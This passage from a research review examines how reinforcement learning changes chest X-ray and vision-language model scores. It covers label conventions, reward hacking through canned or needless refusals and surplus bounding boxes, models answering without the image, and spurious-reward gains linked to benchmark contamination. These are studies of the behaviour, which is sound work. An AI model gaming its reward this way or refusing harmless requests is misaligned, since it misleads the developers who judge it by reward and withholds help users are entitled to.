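| After SFT | 0.282 | 0.264 | 0.299 |
| After SFT and GRPO (ChexReason) | 0.346 | 0.274 | 0.243 |
| NV-Reason-CXR-3B | 0.755 | 0.688 | 0.297 |

GRPO improved the Stanford score by about 4% on the labels shared with the NIH test, compared with 23% on all labels. About 90% of the total gain came from the five labels missing from the NIH test, including about 65% from Lung Opacity alone.

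The comparison between hospitals also changes. ChexReason's score falls by 11% instead of 30% from Stanford to the NIH, while the untrained MedGemma's falls by 20%, so by this measure the model transferred better after training than before. NV-Reason's score still falls by 57%, or by 44% if its Stanford score comes from Myronenko and colleagues' own paper.

The 19% loss from SFT to GRPO on the NIH images does not depend on the choice of labels, because both models faced the same nine. The published scores for each label show where it arose:

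| Label | CheXpert: base | SFT | GRPO | NIH: base | SFT | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atelectasis | 0.288 | 0.229 | 0.240 | 0.300 | 0.264 | 0.260 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.627 | 0.442 | 0.664 | 0.482 | 0.440 | 0.312 |
| Consolidation | 0.000 | 0.205 | 0.000 | 0.029 | 0.200 | 0.178 |
| Edema | 0.174 | 0.385 | 0.132 | 0.522 | 0.526 | 0.429 |
| Lung Lesion | 0.300 | 0.211 | 0.133 | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.179 |
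| No Finding | 0.625 | 0.579 | 0.607 | 0.275 | 0.343 | 0.250 |
| Pleural Other | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.180 | 0.248 | 0.082 |
| Pneumonia | 0.400 | 0.143 | 0.400 | 0.202 | 0.138 | 0.182 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.308 | 0.179 | 0.286 | 0.000 | 0.416 | 0.317 |
| Enlarged Cardiomediastinum | 0.016 | 0.075 | 0.000 | – | – | – |
| Fracture | 0.143 | 0.150 | 0.200 | – | – | – |
| Lung Opacity | 0.748 | 0.161 | 0.743 | – | – | – |
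| Pleural Effusion | 0.634 | 0.464 | 0.625 | – | – | – |
| Support Devices | 0.808 | 0.728 | 0.818 | – | – | – |

Seven of the nine NIH scores fell, with the largest losses in Pleural Other and Cardiomegaly. Lung Lesion and Pneumonia rose.

The jump in Lung Opacity fits part of Berger and colleagues' explanation. If about half of the test images carry this label, as in CheXpert's training studies, a model that wrote "Lung Opacity" every time would score 0.67, so a model could reach 0.743 with little diagnostic skill. SFT had nearly stopped the model from using this very common term, and the reward for CheXpert's labels led the model to use it again.

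GRPO made the model worse on Edema and Consolidation by both hospitals' standards. Scores for these two labels fell on the NIH images and fell much further on the Stanford images, where the supposed convention should have protected them. This counts against the idea that the return of "Lung Opacity" also explains the NIH loss. Under that explanation, the model would write the general "Lung Opacity", leave out the specific "Edema", and get no credit for the patch under NIH labels.

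### How much of the convention do Boston and Stanford share?

Stanford labelled its CheXpert training images with a program that reads radiology reports, but radiologists labelled the official test set by looking at the images. Irvin and colleagues took the majority vote of five radiologists, counting a vote as positive if the radiologist thought the finding was likely. Berger and colleagues describe the Stanford labels as the program's output, but they used 518 frontal images, the same number that Myronenko and colleagues give for the official test set.

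If the two tests are the same, the Boston and Stanford labels have the same names but were assigned by different procedures. The training labels came from reports and left out uncertain findings, while the test labels came from images and included likely ones. *VisualCheXbert* (2021) attempts to correct for the difference between labels drawn from reports and labels drawn from images. The way uncertainty is handled can also affect RL results. In a related task, *Unmentioned Checklist Findings Change How Reinforcement Learning Appears to Improve Chest Radiograph* (2026) found that the apparent benefit of RL depends on how findings not mentioned in a report are handled.

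A model that had learned the quirks of the Boston labelling program would therefore gain little from them at Stanford, but it could still gain from knowing the 14 possible names and which are common.

Learned quirks would be most likely to show up on the held-out Boston images, where both the hospital and the labelling program match the training data. GRPO hardly helped there. At the run's best checkpoints, macro-F1 rose from 0.253 to 0.258 and micro-F1 fell from 0.415 to 0.391. By the last training step, macro-F1 had dropped to 0.242 with the hard reward and 0.232 with the nuanced one, both below the SFT model. MedGemma with a well-chosen prompt and no fine-tuning scored 0.270 macro-F1 and 0.524 micro-F1 on the same images.

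This counts somewhat against the claim that the reward fitted the model to a convention, since the fit should be closest on images like the training images. However, Berger and colleagues did not report the Jaccard score on held-out images, and it could have risen while F1 stayed flat.

### A greater readiness to name findings

One clear effect of GRPO was that the model named more labels. On the held-out Boston images, pooled precision fell from 0.480 to 0.343 and recall rose from 0.365 to 0.455. Dividing recall by precision gives the number of labels the model named for each true one, which rose by about three-quarters, from 0.76 to 1.33.

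The Jaccard reward encourages this in a weak model. Suppose an answer has a Jaccard score of J without some doubtful label, and U is the number of labels in either list. If the doubtful label is right, naming it adds 1/(U + 1) to the reward. If it is wrong, naming it costs J/(U + 1). With a probability p of being right, the label is worth naming when

p > J / (1 + J)

A model whose answers usually match the stored labels perfectly should name only labels with a probability above 50%. If J is one-third, a generous estimate for ChexReason, naming any label with a probability above 25% raises the expected reward. The model's probability estimates come from a training sample that deliberately overrepresents rare findings.

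Such a habit could lower a model's score at a hospital with different frequencies, even if the model recognised disease just as well. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, measured a problem of this kind in supervised classifiers trained without RL. They trained the classifiers on NIH images and tested them on Stanford ones. The classifiers still ranked sick patients above healthy ones nearly as well. For one of them, the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for chance, fell from 0.857 to 0.824. But the cut-offs chosen on NIH data no longer worked, and that classifier's detection rate fell from 42% to under 1% for edema and from 41% to 14% for cardiomegaly.

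Edema and cardiomegaly are also among the labels on which GRPO lost most at the NIH. If differences in what the labels mean were the main cause, the losses should have been largest on the labels where the hospitals agree least. Cohen and colleagues found that cardiomegaly and edema were among the findings that transferred best between datasets, while pneumonia transferred badly to and from the NIH. ChexReason's NIH score instead rose on pneumonia and fell on the other two.

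A change in how readily the model names findings fits this pattern better than a change in how it interprets their names. It would also explain why the NIH score for No Finding fell, though the Stanford score rose slightly. The experiment can't confirm this explanation, because Berger and colleagues published precision and recall only for the Boston images. If it is right, RL fitted the model to its dataset, but more to how often findings occur there than to what their names mean.

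### Did GRPO return the model to its starting point?

Another reading is that SFT disrupted a model that already worked and GRPO reversed the disruption. The average scores suggest this, since after GRPO MedGemma nearly returned to its original score on the Stanford data and matched it to three decimal places on the NIH data.

The individual label scores for Stanford support this. ChexReason's scores differ from the original model's by 0.03 on average, while the SFT model's differ by 0.15. Lung Opacity fell from 0.748 to 0.161 after SFT and returned to 0.743 after RL, and Pneumonia fell from 0.400 to 0.143 and returned to 0.400. The KL penalty cannot have caused the return, because it pulled the model towards the SFT version. More likely, the original model's tendencies were still easy to recover after the brief SFT stage, and they earned more reward. That would be another case of RL strengthening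 what a model already tends to do.

On the NIH data, ChexReason's average score returned to the original model's level only because gains and losses on individual labels happened to cancel out. It did worse than the original on seven labels and much better on Consolidation and Pneumothorax. Its label scores differ from the original model's by 0.10 on average and from the SFT model's by 0.08.

Pneumothorax alone accounts for 83% of the total improvement from SFT in the NIH result. The original MedGemma scored zero on that label, and the SFT model scored 0.416. Without it, the averages would be 0.273 for the original, 0.284 after SFT and 0.234 after GRPO. GRPO would still have lowered the SFT model's score by 18%, but little evidence would remain that SFT taught principles that hold at any hospital.

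The pneumothorax score may not reflect diagnostic ability. Oakden-Rayner found chest drains in 80% of the NIH images with that label. Often the collapsed lung was no longer visible because doctors had already treated it. A model that wrote "Pneumothorax" whenever it detected a drain would do well on such images. Myronenko and colleagues found that NV-Reason reported a pneumothorax that was not there and, when asked, gave a chest drain as its evidence. Berger and colleagues did not test whether their SFT model relied on drains. If it did, its best result on the NIH images came from a shortcut that happens to work at many hospitals.

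### A stronger teacher and a different kind of lesson

SFT and GRPO also used different training data. The SFT stage used 2,000 essays by a much larger model, which makes it a form of distillation, or training a small model to imitate a larger one. The RL stage used 1,000 lists of labels. Berger and colleagues acknowledge the role of distillation and cite earlier work in which an unbiased teacher reduced a student's reliance on spurious features. But that explanation attributes the effect to the teacher, and comparing SFT with RL cannot separate the teacher's effect from that of the training method.

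The experiment also applied GRPO only after SFT, and did not include a version given further SFT on the other 1,000 images instead. If further SFT on their labels had lowered the NIH score by the same amount, the labels would be the cause, as the two-hospital example would suggest.

Myronenko and colleagues at Nvidia published Stanford scores from before and after GRPO, which bear on the claim that the problem lies in RL itself. The scores rose from 0.497 to 0.600 across 14 labels. Averaged over the nine labels in the NIH test, they rose from 0.394 to 0.536 (36%). GRPO with 227,000 cases therefore improved scores on the labels the two hospitals share, at least on Stanford images. *ChestPheNoT* (2026), whose models label the text of radiology reports, found that adding GRPO after SFT barely changed performance on reports like those in training and slightly improved it on NIH reports. Reading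 reports is a different task from reading images, but this result counts against a general rule that RL harms transfer to NIH labels.

### Small numbers

Berger and colleagues reported no confidence intervals or repeated runs, and some of their scores must be based on only a few patients. Chapagai and colleagues counted 10 lung lesions, 16 cases of pneumothorax and 19 of pneumonia in 720 Stanford images labelled by radiologists, a set that appears to include all 518 test images. With so few cases, one patient can change F1 substantially. For Lung Lesion, the SFT model's score of 0.211 would result from two correct detections and 15 errors, and ChexReason's 0.133 from one correct detection and 13 errors, so the difference could be due to a single patient.

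The fall on the NIH images is harder to dismiss, because it is spread over several labels and leaving out pneumothorax barely changes it. Still, if each of nine labels were equally likely to rise or fall, a split at least as uneven as seven to two would occur about 18% of the time. This test is crude because it ignores the size of the changes and treats the labels as independent. Repeating the GRPO stage with several random seeds would show how much of the 19% is due to chance. Scoring the same NIH images under a second set of labels would begin to show how much of the rest depends on the labelling convention.

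## How do vision-language models earn reward without reading the image correctly?

The program that scored ChexReason's answers compared two lists of labels and never processed the X-ray. Most rewards for VLMs work this way, because the stored answer is text and comparing text takes little compute. Unlike a mathematics problem in words, a question about a picture should require information outside the text, but its wording and answer options often narrow the choice enough for a good guess. If the model writes that the image shows a fracture, a program that processes only text cannot check whether it does.

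A vision-language model can get more reward by guessing the most common answer than by using the image. In the older dataset, "yes" was the right answer to 87% of the questions beginning "Do you see a". On these questions, a model that reads images correctly 80% of the time would get an average reward of 0.80 by answering from the image and 0.87 by always answering "yes". Even when the model fails to find the object, "yes" is still right 63% of the time, so it gets more reward on average by answering "yes" anyway.

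### A reward for refusing

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how models respond to rewards that use more or less information about the right answer. They trained versions of Alibaba's VLM Qwen3-VL with 2, 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, first with SFT and then with GRPO. The models received images paired with requests, and had to help with harmless requests and refuse dangerous ones.

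Their simplest reward, called outcome-only, searches the answer for phrases such as "I cannot" and compares the result with the stored risk level. A refusal earns 3 points if the request is dangerous and loses 1.5 if it is harmless. Answering loses 3 points on a dangerous request and earns 1.5 on a harmless one. If p is the probability that a request is dangerous, refusing pays better when

3p − 1.5(1 − p) > −3p + 1.5(1 − p)

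which holds whenever p is above one-third. In the training set without borderline cases, 36% of the requests were dangerous, so a model that refused every request without processing the image would earn more than one that answered every request. A penalty of 0.01 points per word makes short refusals more attractive still. On borderline requests, refusing always earns 1.5 points more than answering.

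The answer-aware reward adds points for sharing words with a reference answer and no longer favours refusing borderline requests. A third version, the evidence-aware reward, also checks what the answer mentions from the image.

A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, judged the results with access to the image, the risk level and the reference answer. The Reward Hacking Rate is the share of the RL model's answers that this judge classed as hacking, which mostly meant needless refusals, canned refusals and replies that ignored the question. On requests with a clear risk level, the rates were:

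| Parameters | Outcome-only | Answer-aware | Evidence-aware (keywords) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

Larger models and models trained with the answer-aware reward hacked less. Adding borderline requests to the training and test data raised the smallest model's hacking rate under the outcome-only reward to 48.1%.

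The SFT model might have failed on the same requests, so this rate alone cannot show that RL caused the failures. Yao and colleagues also calculated a Newly Rewarded Failure Rate, which is the same share counted only over requests where the training reward scores the RL model's answer above the SFT model's. Suppose 40 of 100 answers are hacks, the reward rose on 50, and 30 of those 50 are hacks. The Reward Hacking Rate is 40% and the Newly Rewarded Failure Rate is 60%. When the second rate exceeds the first, the gains in reward have gone disproportionately to failures. This happened with both the outcome-only and the answer-aware reward, at 2 billion and 32 billion parameters, though the gap was smaller with the better reward.

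Yao and colleagues conclude that RL creates new failures. The Newly Rewarded Failure Rate doesn't quite establish this, because it doesn't account for whether the SFT model also failed on the same request. Better evidence comes from their side-by-side comparison, in which the judge scored both models' answers from 0 to 10. With the outcome-only reward, the 32-billion-parameter model did worse after RL on 54.9% of requests, and its average score across all requests fell by 0.64 points. With the answer-aware reward, it did worse on 26.4%, and its average score rose slightly.

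At least a third of the largest model's answers therefore got worse under the outcome-only reward without the judge labeling them as hacks. The per-word penalty may be one reason. Before that penalty, the reward is the same for any reply that isn't a refusal, so a terse reply to a harmless question scores higher than a full one.

The experiment shows what happens under a bad reward but gives little evidence of how common such rewards are, because Yao and colleagues deliberately made the outcome-only reward lopsided. They also relied on a single model as judge without a large human check, and the trained model, the reference answers and the judge all come from the Qwen family.

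A stress test went further, giving 5 points for one exact sentence of refusal and at most 1 point for anything else. GRPO's hacking rate was 48% to 53%, depending on model size. RLOO, which compares each answer with the average of the others in its group, reached 67% to 68%. The rate for DAPO, a variant of GRPO with different clipping, fell from 67% at 2 billion parameters to 46% at 8 billion. Since the best policy under this reward is to repeat the sentence every time, the test mostly measures how fast each algorithm learns to do so.

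Yao and colleagues trained a model on chart questions with a reward for correct formatting alone. The reward rose 4.7-fold, while accuracy rose only 1.1-fold. Because the reward did not depend on the chart, a developer could have learned almost nothing from the reward curve about how well the model read charts. Yu and colleagues report a case in which reward rose while accuracy fell.

### Paying for visual evidence

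One remedy is to reward the model for citing what is in the image. For the evidence-aware reward, another Qwen model listed the objects, people and actions in each training image, with about 19 entries per image on average. The reward then added points for words on the list and deducted points for words in neither the list nor the reference answer.

The table shows that this raised the hacking rate at every model size, by 2.2 to 3.4 percentage points. The formula suggests why. Matching one of 19 entries adds about 0.17 points and matching four adds about 0.34, whatever the answer goes on to do with those words. A refusal that mentions a knife in the picture scores higher than the same refusal without the knife. (The reward scales these points down for dangerous requests, but not for harmless ones.)

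On charts, Yao and colleagues replaced the word list with Qwen3-VL-235B, which checked whether the image supported the answer's claims. The hacking rate fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that visual evidence helps only if the verifier is reliable.

That is plausible, but the comparison changes two things at once, since the keywords were tested on refusals and the judge on charts. The chart judge was also used to measure hacking afterwards, so some of the improvement could come from learning what that judge accepts. The effects are also small. On the 320-item test set for clear-cut requests, 2.2 points is about seven answers. The rise under keywords is more convincing because it appeared in all four models.

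### Boxes around missing objects

In *VLM-R1*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters to draw boxes around listed objects. The reward, which was not designed to be exploitable, was mean average precision (mAP), the standard score for this task. It combines precision and recall within each object category and then averages over the categories.

The standard scoring software skips any category that doesn't occur in the data being scored. Researchers normally run it on a whole dataset, where every category occurs somewhere and false boxes count against the model. When used as a reward, however, it scored one image at a time. Each prompt listed the objects in the image plus one to three descriptions taken from other images. If the prompt asked for a dog and the image had none, boxes labelled "dog" did not lower the reward, but leaving out an object that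 was present did. The model learned to predict every category on the list, often several times, and its answers grew much longer.

Before fine-tuning, the model had an mAP of 14.2 on a whole dataset of everyday photographs. Training with mAP as the reward lowered it to 11.8, and a looser variant of the same reward lowered it to 11.4. Shen and colleagues added a penalty for surplus boxes, so a model that draws twelve boxes on an image with three objects keeps only a quarter of the reward. With this penalty, mAP rose to 21.1, compared with 18.5 for supervised fine-tuning.

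The fix worked because the loophole was visible in the length of the answers and easy to measure with a count. But it only counts the boxes the model drew and doesn't check whether the model identified anything. ChexReason also named more findings after RL, even though its reward penalized wrong ones.

### Taking the image away

The simplest test for guessing is to remove the image and ask the question again. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested four leading models this way on six benchmarks and found that they kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. They also fine-tuned a text-only model with 3 billion parameters on about 573,000 chest X-ray questions, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat the leading multimodal models and outperformed radiologists by more than 10% on average. Although this fine-tuning did not use RL, a reward for matching the same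 stored answers would reinforce the use of the same cues in the questions.

Percentages of accuracy kept can mislead, because some of what a model keeps is luck. A model that scores 70% on yes-or-no questions with the image and 50% without it has kept 71% of its accuracy by tossing a coin. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, correct for this with

ρ = (a_blind − c) / (a_image − c)

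where a_blind and a_image are accuracy without and with the image and c is the accuracy of chance guessing. For one Qwen model, two benchmarks looked equally easy to answer blind before the correction, with ratios of 0.83 and 0.85. Afterwards they were at 0.27 and 0.66.

How much a model can guess without the image depends on the questions and on the model. In *HumanVQA* (2026), accuracy was 57% to 94% with the image and 49% to 60% without it. *PathoJev* (2026) presents two models for pathology slides that both score about 95% on the same benchmark with the images. Without the images, the smaller model scores 62% and the larger 86%. Answer options can make guessing even easier. On one multiple-choice task with a fixed layout in *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026), a 31-billion-parameter model scored 100% without the images.

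In other studies, however, models did worse without the images. Removing them in *LiteMedCoT-VL* (2026) lowered two Qwen models' accuracy on medical questions by 16 and 17 percentage points. In *RadImageNet-VQA* (2025), a set of questions about CT and MRI scans, accuracy without images fell close to chance. Without images, MedGemma-4B nearly always chose "no pathology seen", which is correct only for normal scans.

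The order of the answer options can also affect accuracy. In *Is There Knowledge Left to Extract?*, McLaughlin, Shubin and colleagues (2026) gave MedGemma-4B 100 Stanford X-rays, half of them with pneumonia. The model was right 56% of the time when "Pneumonia" was the first option and 75% when "No Pneumonia" was. RL could strengthen this kind of bias if the correct answer appears more often in one position in the training set.

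### Swapping the image

Removing an image puts a model in an unusual situation, so its response may not reflect how it behaves when the image is there. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) instead replaced the X-ray with another patient's. If the question is whether there is an effusion and the two patients have opposite labels, the answer should change.

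One medical VLM answered "yes" to every question, so its answers never changed. It scored 48% on 2,548 questions, below the 55% scored by a language model that received only the questions. Three other VLMs responded to the image, but when the label changed, they changed only 48% to 54% of the answers they had gotten right.

Most of the unchanged answers may come from misreading the second image rather than guessing from the question. Lotfinia and colleagues also tested a classifier that receives only the X-ray, so it cannot use the question's wording, and it changed just 60% of its answers. The share that needs another explanation is therefore closer to 10 percentage points than 50.

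### Does RL weaken the link to the image?

These tests mostly describe models as their developers released them. Isolating the effect of RL requires running the tests before and after RL training. *Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Krishna Murali and Vashist, 2026) did this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B and two versions of it that another group had trained with RL, one on text-only medical questions and one on medical questions with images. The follow-up, *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (Zafar, Krishna Murali and colleagues, 2026), added a test without any image. Both papers used 400 questions from four medical benchmarks.

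| | Before RL | RL on text | RL on images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the correct image | 56.5% | 56.3% | 58.8% |
| Accuracy with a grey image | 43.5% | 44.8% | 46.3% |
| Accuracy with no image | 34.5% | 47.0% | 54.8% |
| Answers that changed with a shuffled image | 48.2% | 50.0% | 39.8% |

In the third row, the model lost 22 percentage points without the image before RL and only 4 after RL on images. When a grey image replaced the real one, the loss hardly changed, from 13.0 to 12.5 points. The original model did worse with no image than with a grey one, which suggests that the missing input itself disrupted its answers. RL may have taught it to answer prompts without an image normally, without changing how much it relies on real images.

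The last row is better evidence that RL on images weakened the link, though it amounts to only about 34 of 400 questions. An unchanged answer can also be correct, because the liver may be normal in both scans. The two papers give the same results for shuffled images, but the first describes these images as other pictures from the benchmark and the second as the original picture cut into scrambled patches. The 2.3-point gain in accuracy was not statistically significant.

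Zafar and colleagues also found that when the written reasoning of the model trained on images described something in the picture that the question had not mentioned, the model's answer stayed the same after the shuffle 61% of the time, compared with 55% before RL. In one case, they asked whether a liver was normal and supplied a chest X-ray. The model trained on text wrote that a chest X-ray gives no detailed view of the liver, then described a liver of normal size and shape. Asadi and colleagues found that leading models given no image still confidently described one in more than 60% of cases, so a detailed description is poor evidence that a model used the picture.

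### Training on blank images

Several groups have removed the images from training instead of from the test. Ye and colleagues used GRPO to train a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on geometry problems, and in some runs replaced every diagram with a plain grey rectangle. They then tested all the models with the real diagrams. Accuracy was 17.5% before training. It rose by 23.8 percentage points with real diagrams and by 12.5, about half as much, with grey rectangles. For a 7-billion-parameter model, training with grey rectangles produced 78% of the gain from training with real diagrams.

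Two other papers report the same effect. *Understanding the Role of Hallucination in Reinforcement Post-Training of Multimodal Reasoning Models* (2026) found it on the same geometry problems, both with blank diagrams and with wrong ones. In *SeePhys Pro*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found it in physics and, by deleting text from the questions, traced it partly to cues in the wording. *Thinking with Deltas* (2026) ran similar experiments on six benchmarks, where a text-only set-up averaged 56.3% and the standard one 55.8%.

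These models still used images during the test. When Ye and colleagues removed the diagrams from the test, nearly all of the improvement disappeared, whether the model had trained on real diagrams or grey ones. The models had become better at solving geometry problems with a diagram, but they had not learned this from diagrams. Better formatting cannot account for the improvement, because training on grey diagrams recovered about the same share of the gain on questions where the original model had already given a readable answer. A higher score on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model's vision has improved.

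Image reading can even get worse during training. Ye and colleagues measured it separately by asking for the coordinates of a named point in a plot. Each question came with two plots that had different answers, and the model had to get both right, so a model that ignored the plots would score zero. In two longer runs on real diagrams, in which training also changed the image encoder, geometry accuracy rose from 17.5% to about 44% while the plot score fell from 45.5% to about 41%. In shorter runs with a fixed encoder, the plot score stayed about the same, with a slight improvement for the 7-billion-parameter model.

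Ye and colleagues then built training questions that a model cannot answer from the text alone, such as asking for the x-coordinate of the lowest point in a plot. Training on these questions with ordinary GRPO and a reward for correctness and format raised the larger model's accuracy on crowded new plots from 42.5% to 87.5%. Replacing the plots with grey images during training now produced almost no gain. When they kept the plots but added a caption containing the answer, the gain shrank by nearly two-thirds.

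## Why can random or wrong rewards raise a benchmark score?

Models trained on grey rectangles still got better at geometry, because their reward depended on the right answer. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) removed that dependence too. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an Alibaba language model specialised in mathematics, with a reward of 1 or 0 assigned at random. Its accuracy on MATH-500, a public set of 500 mathematics problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points when correct answers were rewarded.

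A model cannot exploit a random reward, because every answer receives the same reward on average. With the X-ray labels and the surplus boxes, by contrast, a shortcut earned more reward than doing the task as intended. The benchmark score rose while the expected reward stayed flat, so the gain must come from something the model could already do or from the training algorithm. Contamination is one possible explanation, since the MATH problems had been public since 2021.

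### Five rewards

Shao and colleagues trained the model with GRPO on a separate set of math problems, sampling 16 answers to each and leaving out the KL penalty. For the majority reward, they rewarded answers that matched the one the model gave most often before training. For the incorrect reward, they kept only the problems on which that answer was wrong, and rewarded the model for giving it. For the format reward, they rewarded any answer in a box, the format specified in the model's default prompt. The model scored 49.4% before training.

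| Reward | Gain on MATH-500 (points) | Score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 29.1 | 78.5% |
| Majority answer | 27.1 | 76.5% |
| Incorrect answer | 24.1 | 73.5% |
| Random | 21.4 | 70.8% |
| Format | 13.8 | 63.2% |

Only the random reward carries no information. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of the incorrect labels are close to correct, so rewarding answers that match them also reinforces mostly sound reasoning. The model must also give a readable final answer to receive any reward, so the incorrect reward is partly a format reward.

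The effect depended on the model and the benchmark. Random and incorrect rewards barely helped Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo2-7B, and sometimes made them worse. On the 2024 AIME, random rewards raised Qwen's score by 10.2 points, and correct rewards raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 AIME, which was new to every model in the study, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and the other four rewards changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. These figures are rough because the AIME has only 30 problems.

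### A low starting score

Qwen2.5-Math-7B can make most of the same gain without further training if its prompts leave out the chat template, which formats a question as a turn in a dialogue. In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured the base model at 50.6% on MATH-500 with Qwen's official template and 72.2% without it. The base model had not been through the later training that teaches Qwen's chat models to use that format.

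Other changes to the prompt work nearly as well. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up post by the team that ran the random-reward experiment, reports that an irrelevant prompt added 19.4 points over the default one. *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports that putting a single example in the prompt raised the score from 51.0% to 75.4%. It also found that the untrained model repeated itself in as many as 20% of its MATH-500 answers, compared with about 2% for a small Llama model, so any training that reduced repetition would have raised its score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that many reported gains from RL, including these, were measured against underestimated starting scores.

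The random reward therefore brought the model to 70.8%, slightly below the 72.2% it could score untrained with a better prompt. Correct rewards brought it about six points above that untrained score. A poor prompt explains why the model had so much room to improve, but not how a random reward could produce the improvement. It also doesn't explain whether the 72.2% reflects reasoning or memory.

### Answering half a question

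To test whether models had memorized benchmark problems, Wu and colleagues cut off the end of each one. In one example, they gave the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The model completed the question exactly as it appears in MATH-500, which asks how many such n make 2²⁴ a perfect nth power, and correctly answered 7. The table shows the results when models received the first 60% of each problem, alongside their accuracy on whole problems. LiveMathBench is a newer benchmark, and the version used here dates from May 2025.

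| Model and benchmark | Rest of problem reproduced exactly | Correct answer from 60% | Correct answer from whole problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% | 72.2% |
| Llama3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 2.0% | 7.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B, LiveMathBench | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The last column weakens two of the comparisons. This version of Llama could answer hardly any whole problems in the same set-up, so its 2.4% is weak evidence about memory. Llama's instruction-tuned version is a fairer comparison. It answered 43.6% of whole problems and 15.0% of the shortened ones, so it kept about a third of its accuracy, while Qwen kept about three-quarters. Qwen's 2.0% on LiveMathBench is also weak evidence, because it scored only 7.0% on the whole problems.

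The first column is better evidence, because reproducing a problem's wording takes no mathematical skill. Qwen reproduced more than half of the MATH-500 problems but none of those in LiveMathBench. It also reproduced 20% of the 2024 AIME problems and none from 2025, and random rewards helped it more on the 2024 problems than on the 2025 ones. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME was 13.3% whether it received the whole problem or 40% of it.

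The chat template seems to suppress this recall. Qwen's accuracy on the shortened MATH-500 problems fell from 53.6% without the template to 20.2% with it. Training the model to work within the template could therefore restore its recall of memorised answers as well as its other abilities.

A model that has memorised a problem may still solve it by reasoning. Shao and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered versions of benchmark problems with different numbers, which it could not have done by repeating a stored answer. The model may have memorised methods as well as solutions.

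### Arithmetic that no model had seen

To remove contamination altogether, Wu and colleagues wrote a program that generates random arithmetic expressions, built from whole numbers up to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 such problems and tested it on 300 others. Because the answers have many decimal places, an all-or-nothing reward would almost always have been zero. The reward for correctness was instead

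r = 1 − 0.5 · min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 · min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

where a is the model's answer and b the right one. An answer of 100.5 instead of 100 would earn about 0.75.

With this reward, the model improved steadily and eventually did better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random and incorrect rewards gave small, unstable gains on five-step problems, but these faded on ten-step problems. Wu and colleagues attribute the five-step gains to better formatting. Rewarding the model for being wrong quickly ruined its performance.

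Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, rather than Qwen's general strength in mathematics, explains the gains on MATH-500. Their experiment supports this less firmly than they suggest, because the new problems were both unseen and hard. On the ten-step problems, the model typically gave the digits of its answer a probability of around 0.5, compared with consistently high probabilities on MATH-500. If random rewards help only where a model is already confident, they would have failed on these arithmetic problems with or without contamination. A better test would use new problems that the model can mostly solve.

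### Looking for recall inside the model

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of recall in the internal workings of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They compared the model before and after training with spurious rewards, and treated a benchmark problem as leaked if the model answered it incorrectly before training and correctly afterward.

Their first measure was perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text predictable:

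PPL = exp(−(1/T) Σ_t log P(y_t | x, y_<t))

Here T is the number of tokens in the text. A model that gave every token a probability of 0.5 would have a perplexity of 2, and one that gave every token a probability of 1 would have a perplexity of 1. During training with incorrect rewards, Qwen's perplexity fell on the correct MATH-500 answers but rose on the full text, which means it got better at predicting the answers and worse at predicting the text around them. In Llama and OLMo both measures rose, and on LiveMathBench Qwen's perplexity stayed high. Yan and colleagues interpret this pattern as a sign of a shortcut from the problem to a stored answer.

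The next probe, patching, copies the activations of one layer from the trained model into the untrained one and checks whether the untrained model then answers correctly. Copying activations from the multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the parts of a layer where researchers believe models store facts, worked much better than copying them from the attention heads, which move information between tokens. Copying from the MLPs worked well up to layer 20 of 28 and poorly from layer 21. In Llama it hardly worked at any layer.

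Since copies from early layers also worked, patching alone does not pinpoint where retrieval happens. Yan and colleagues settled on layers 18 to 20 by combining patching with other measurements. For example, a simple classifier using the model's activations best distinguished leaked problems from others at layer 20.

They then restored the MLP weights in layers 18 to 20 to their values before RL. Accuracy on the leaked MATH-500 problems fell from 98% to 86%, but accuracy on problems the model had got right all along barely changed. Restoring layers 21 and 22 lowered accuracy on the leaked problems by only 6 points.

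Two details complicate the interpretation. The untrained model scored 78% on the leaked problems in this test, although Yan and colleagues had selected those problems because the model got them wrong. Many of the earlier failures must therefore have depended on the prompt or on chance in sampling, which is as consistent with explaining the gains by a low starting score as with explaining them by recall. Restoring layers 18 to 20 also lowered accuracy on MinervaMath, another benchmark, from 88% to 72%. Yan and colleagues count MinervaMath as contaminated, but Qwen could complete only one of its 272 problems in Wu and colleagues' test. These layers may therefore hold something more general than memorised benchmark answers.

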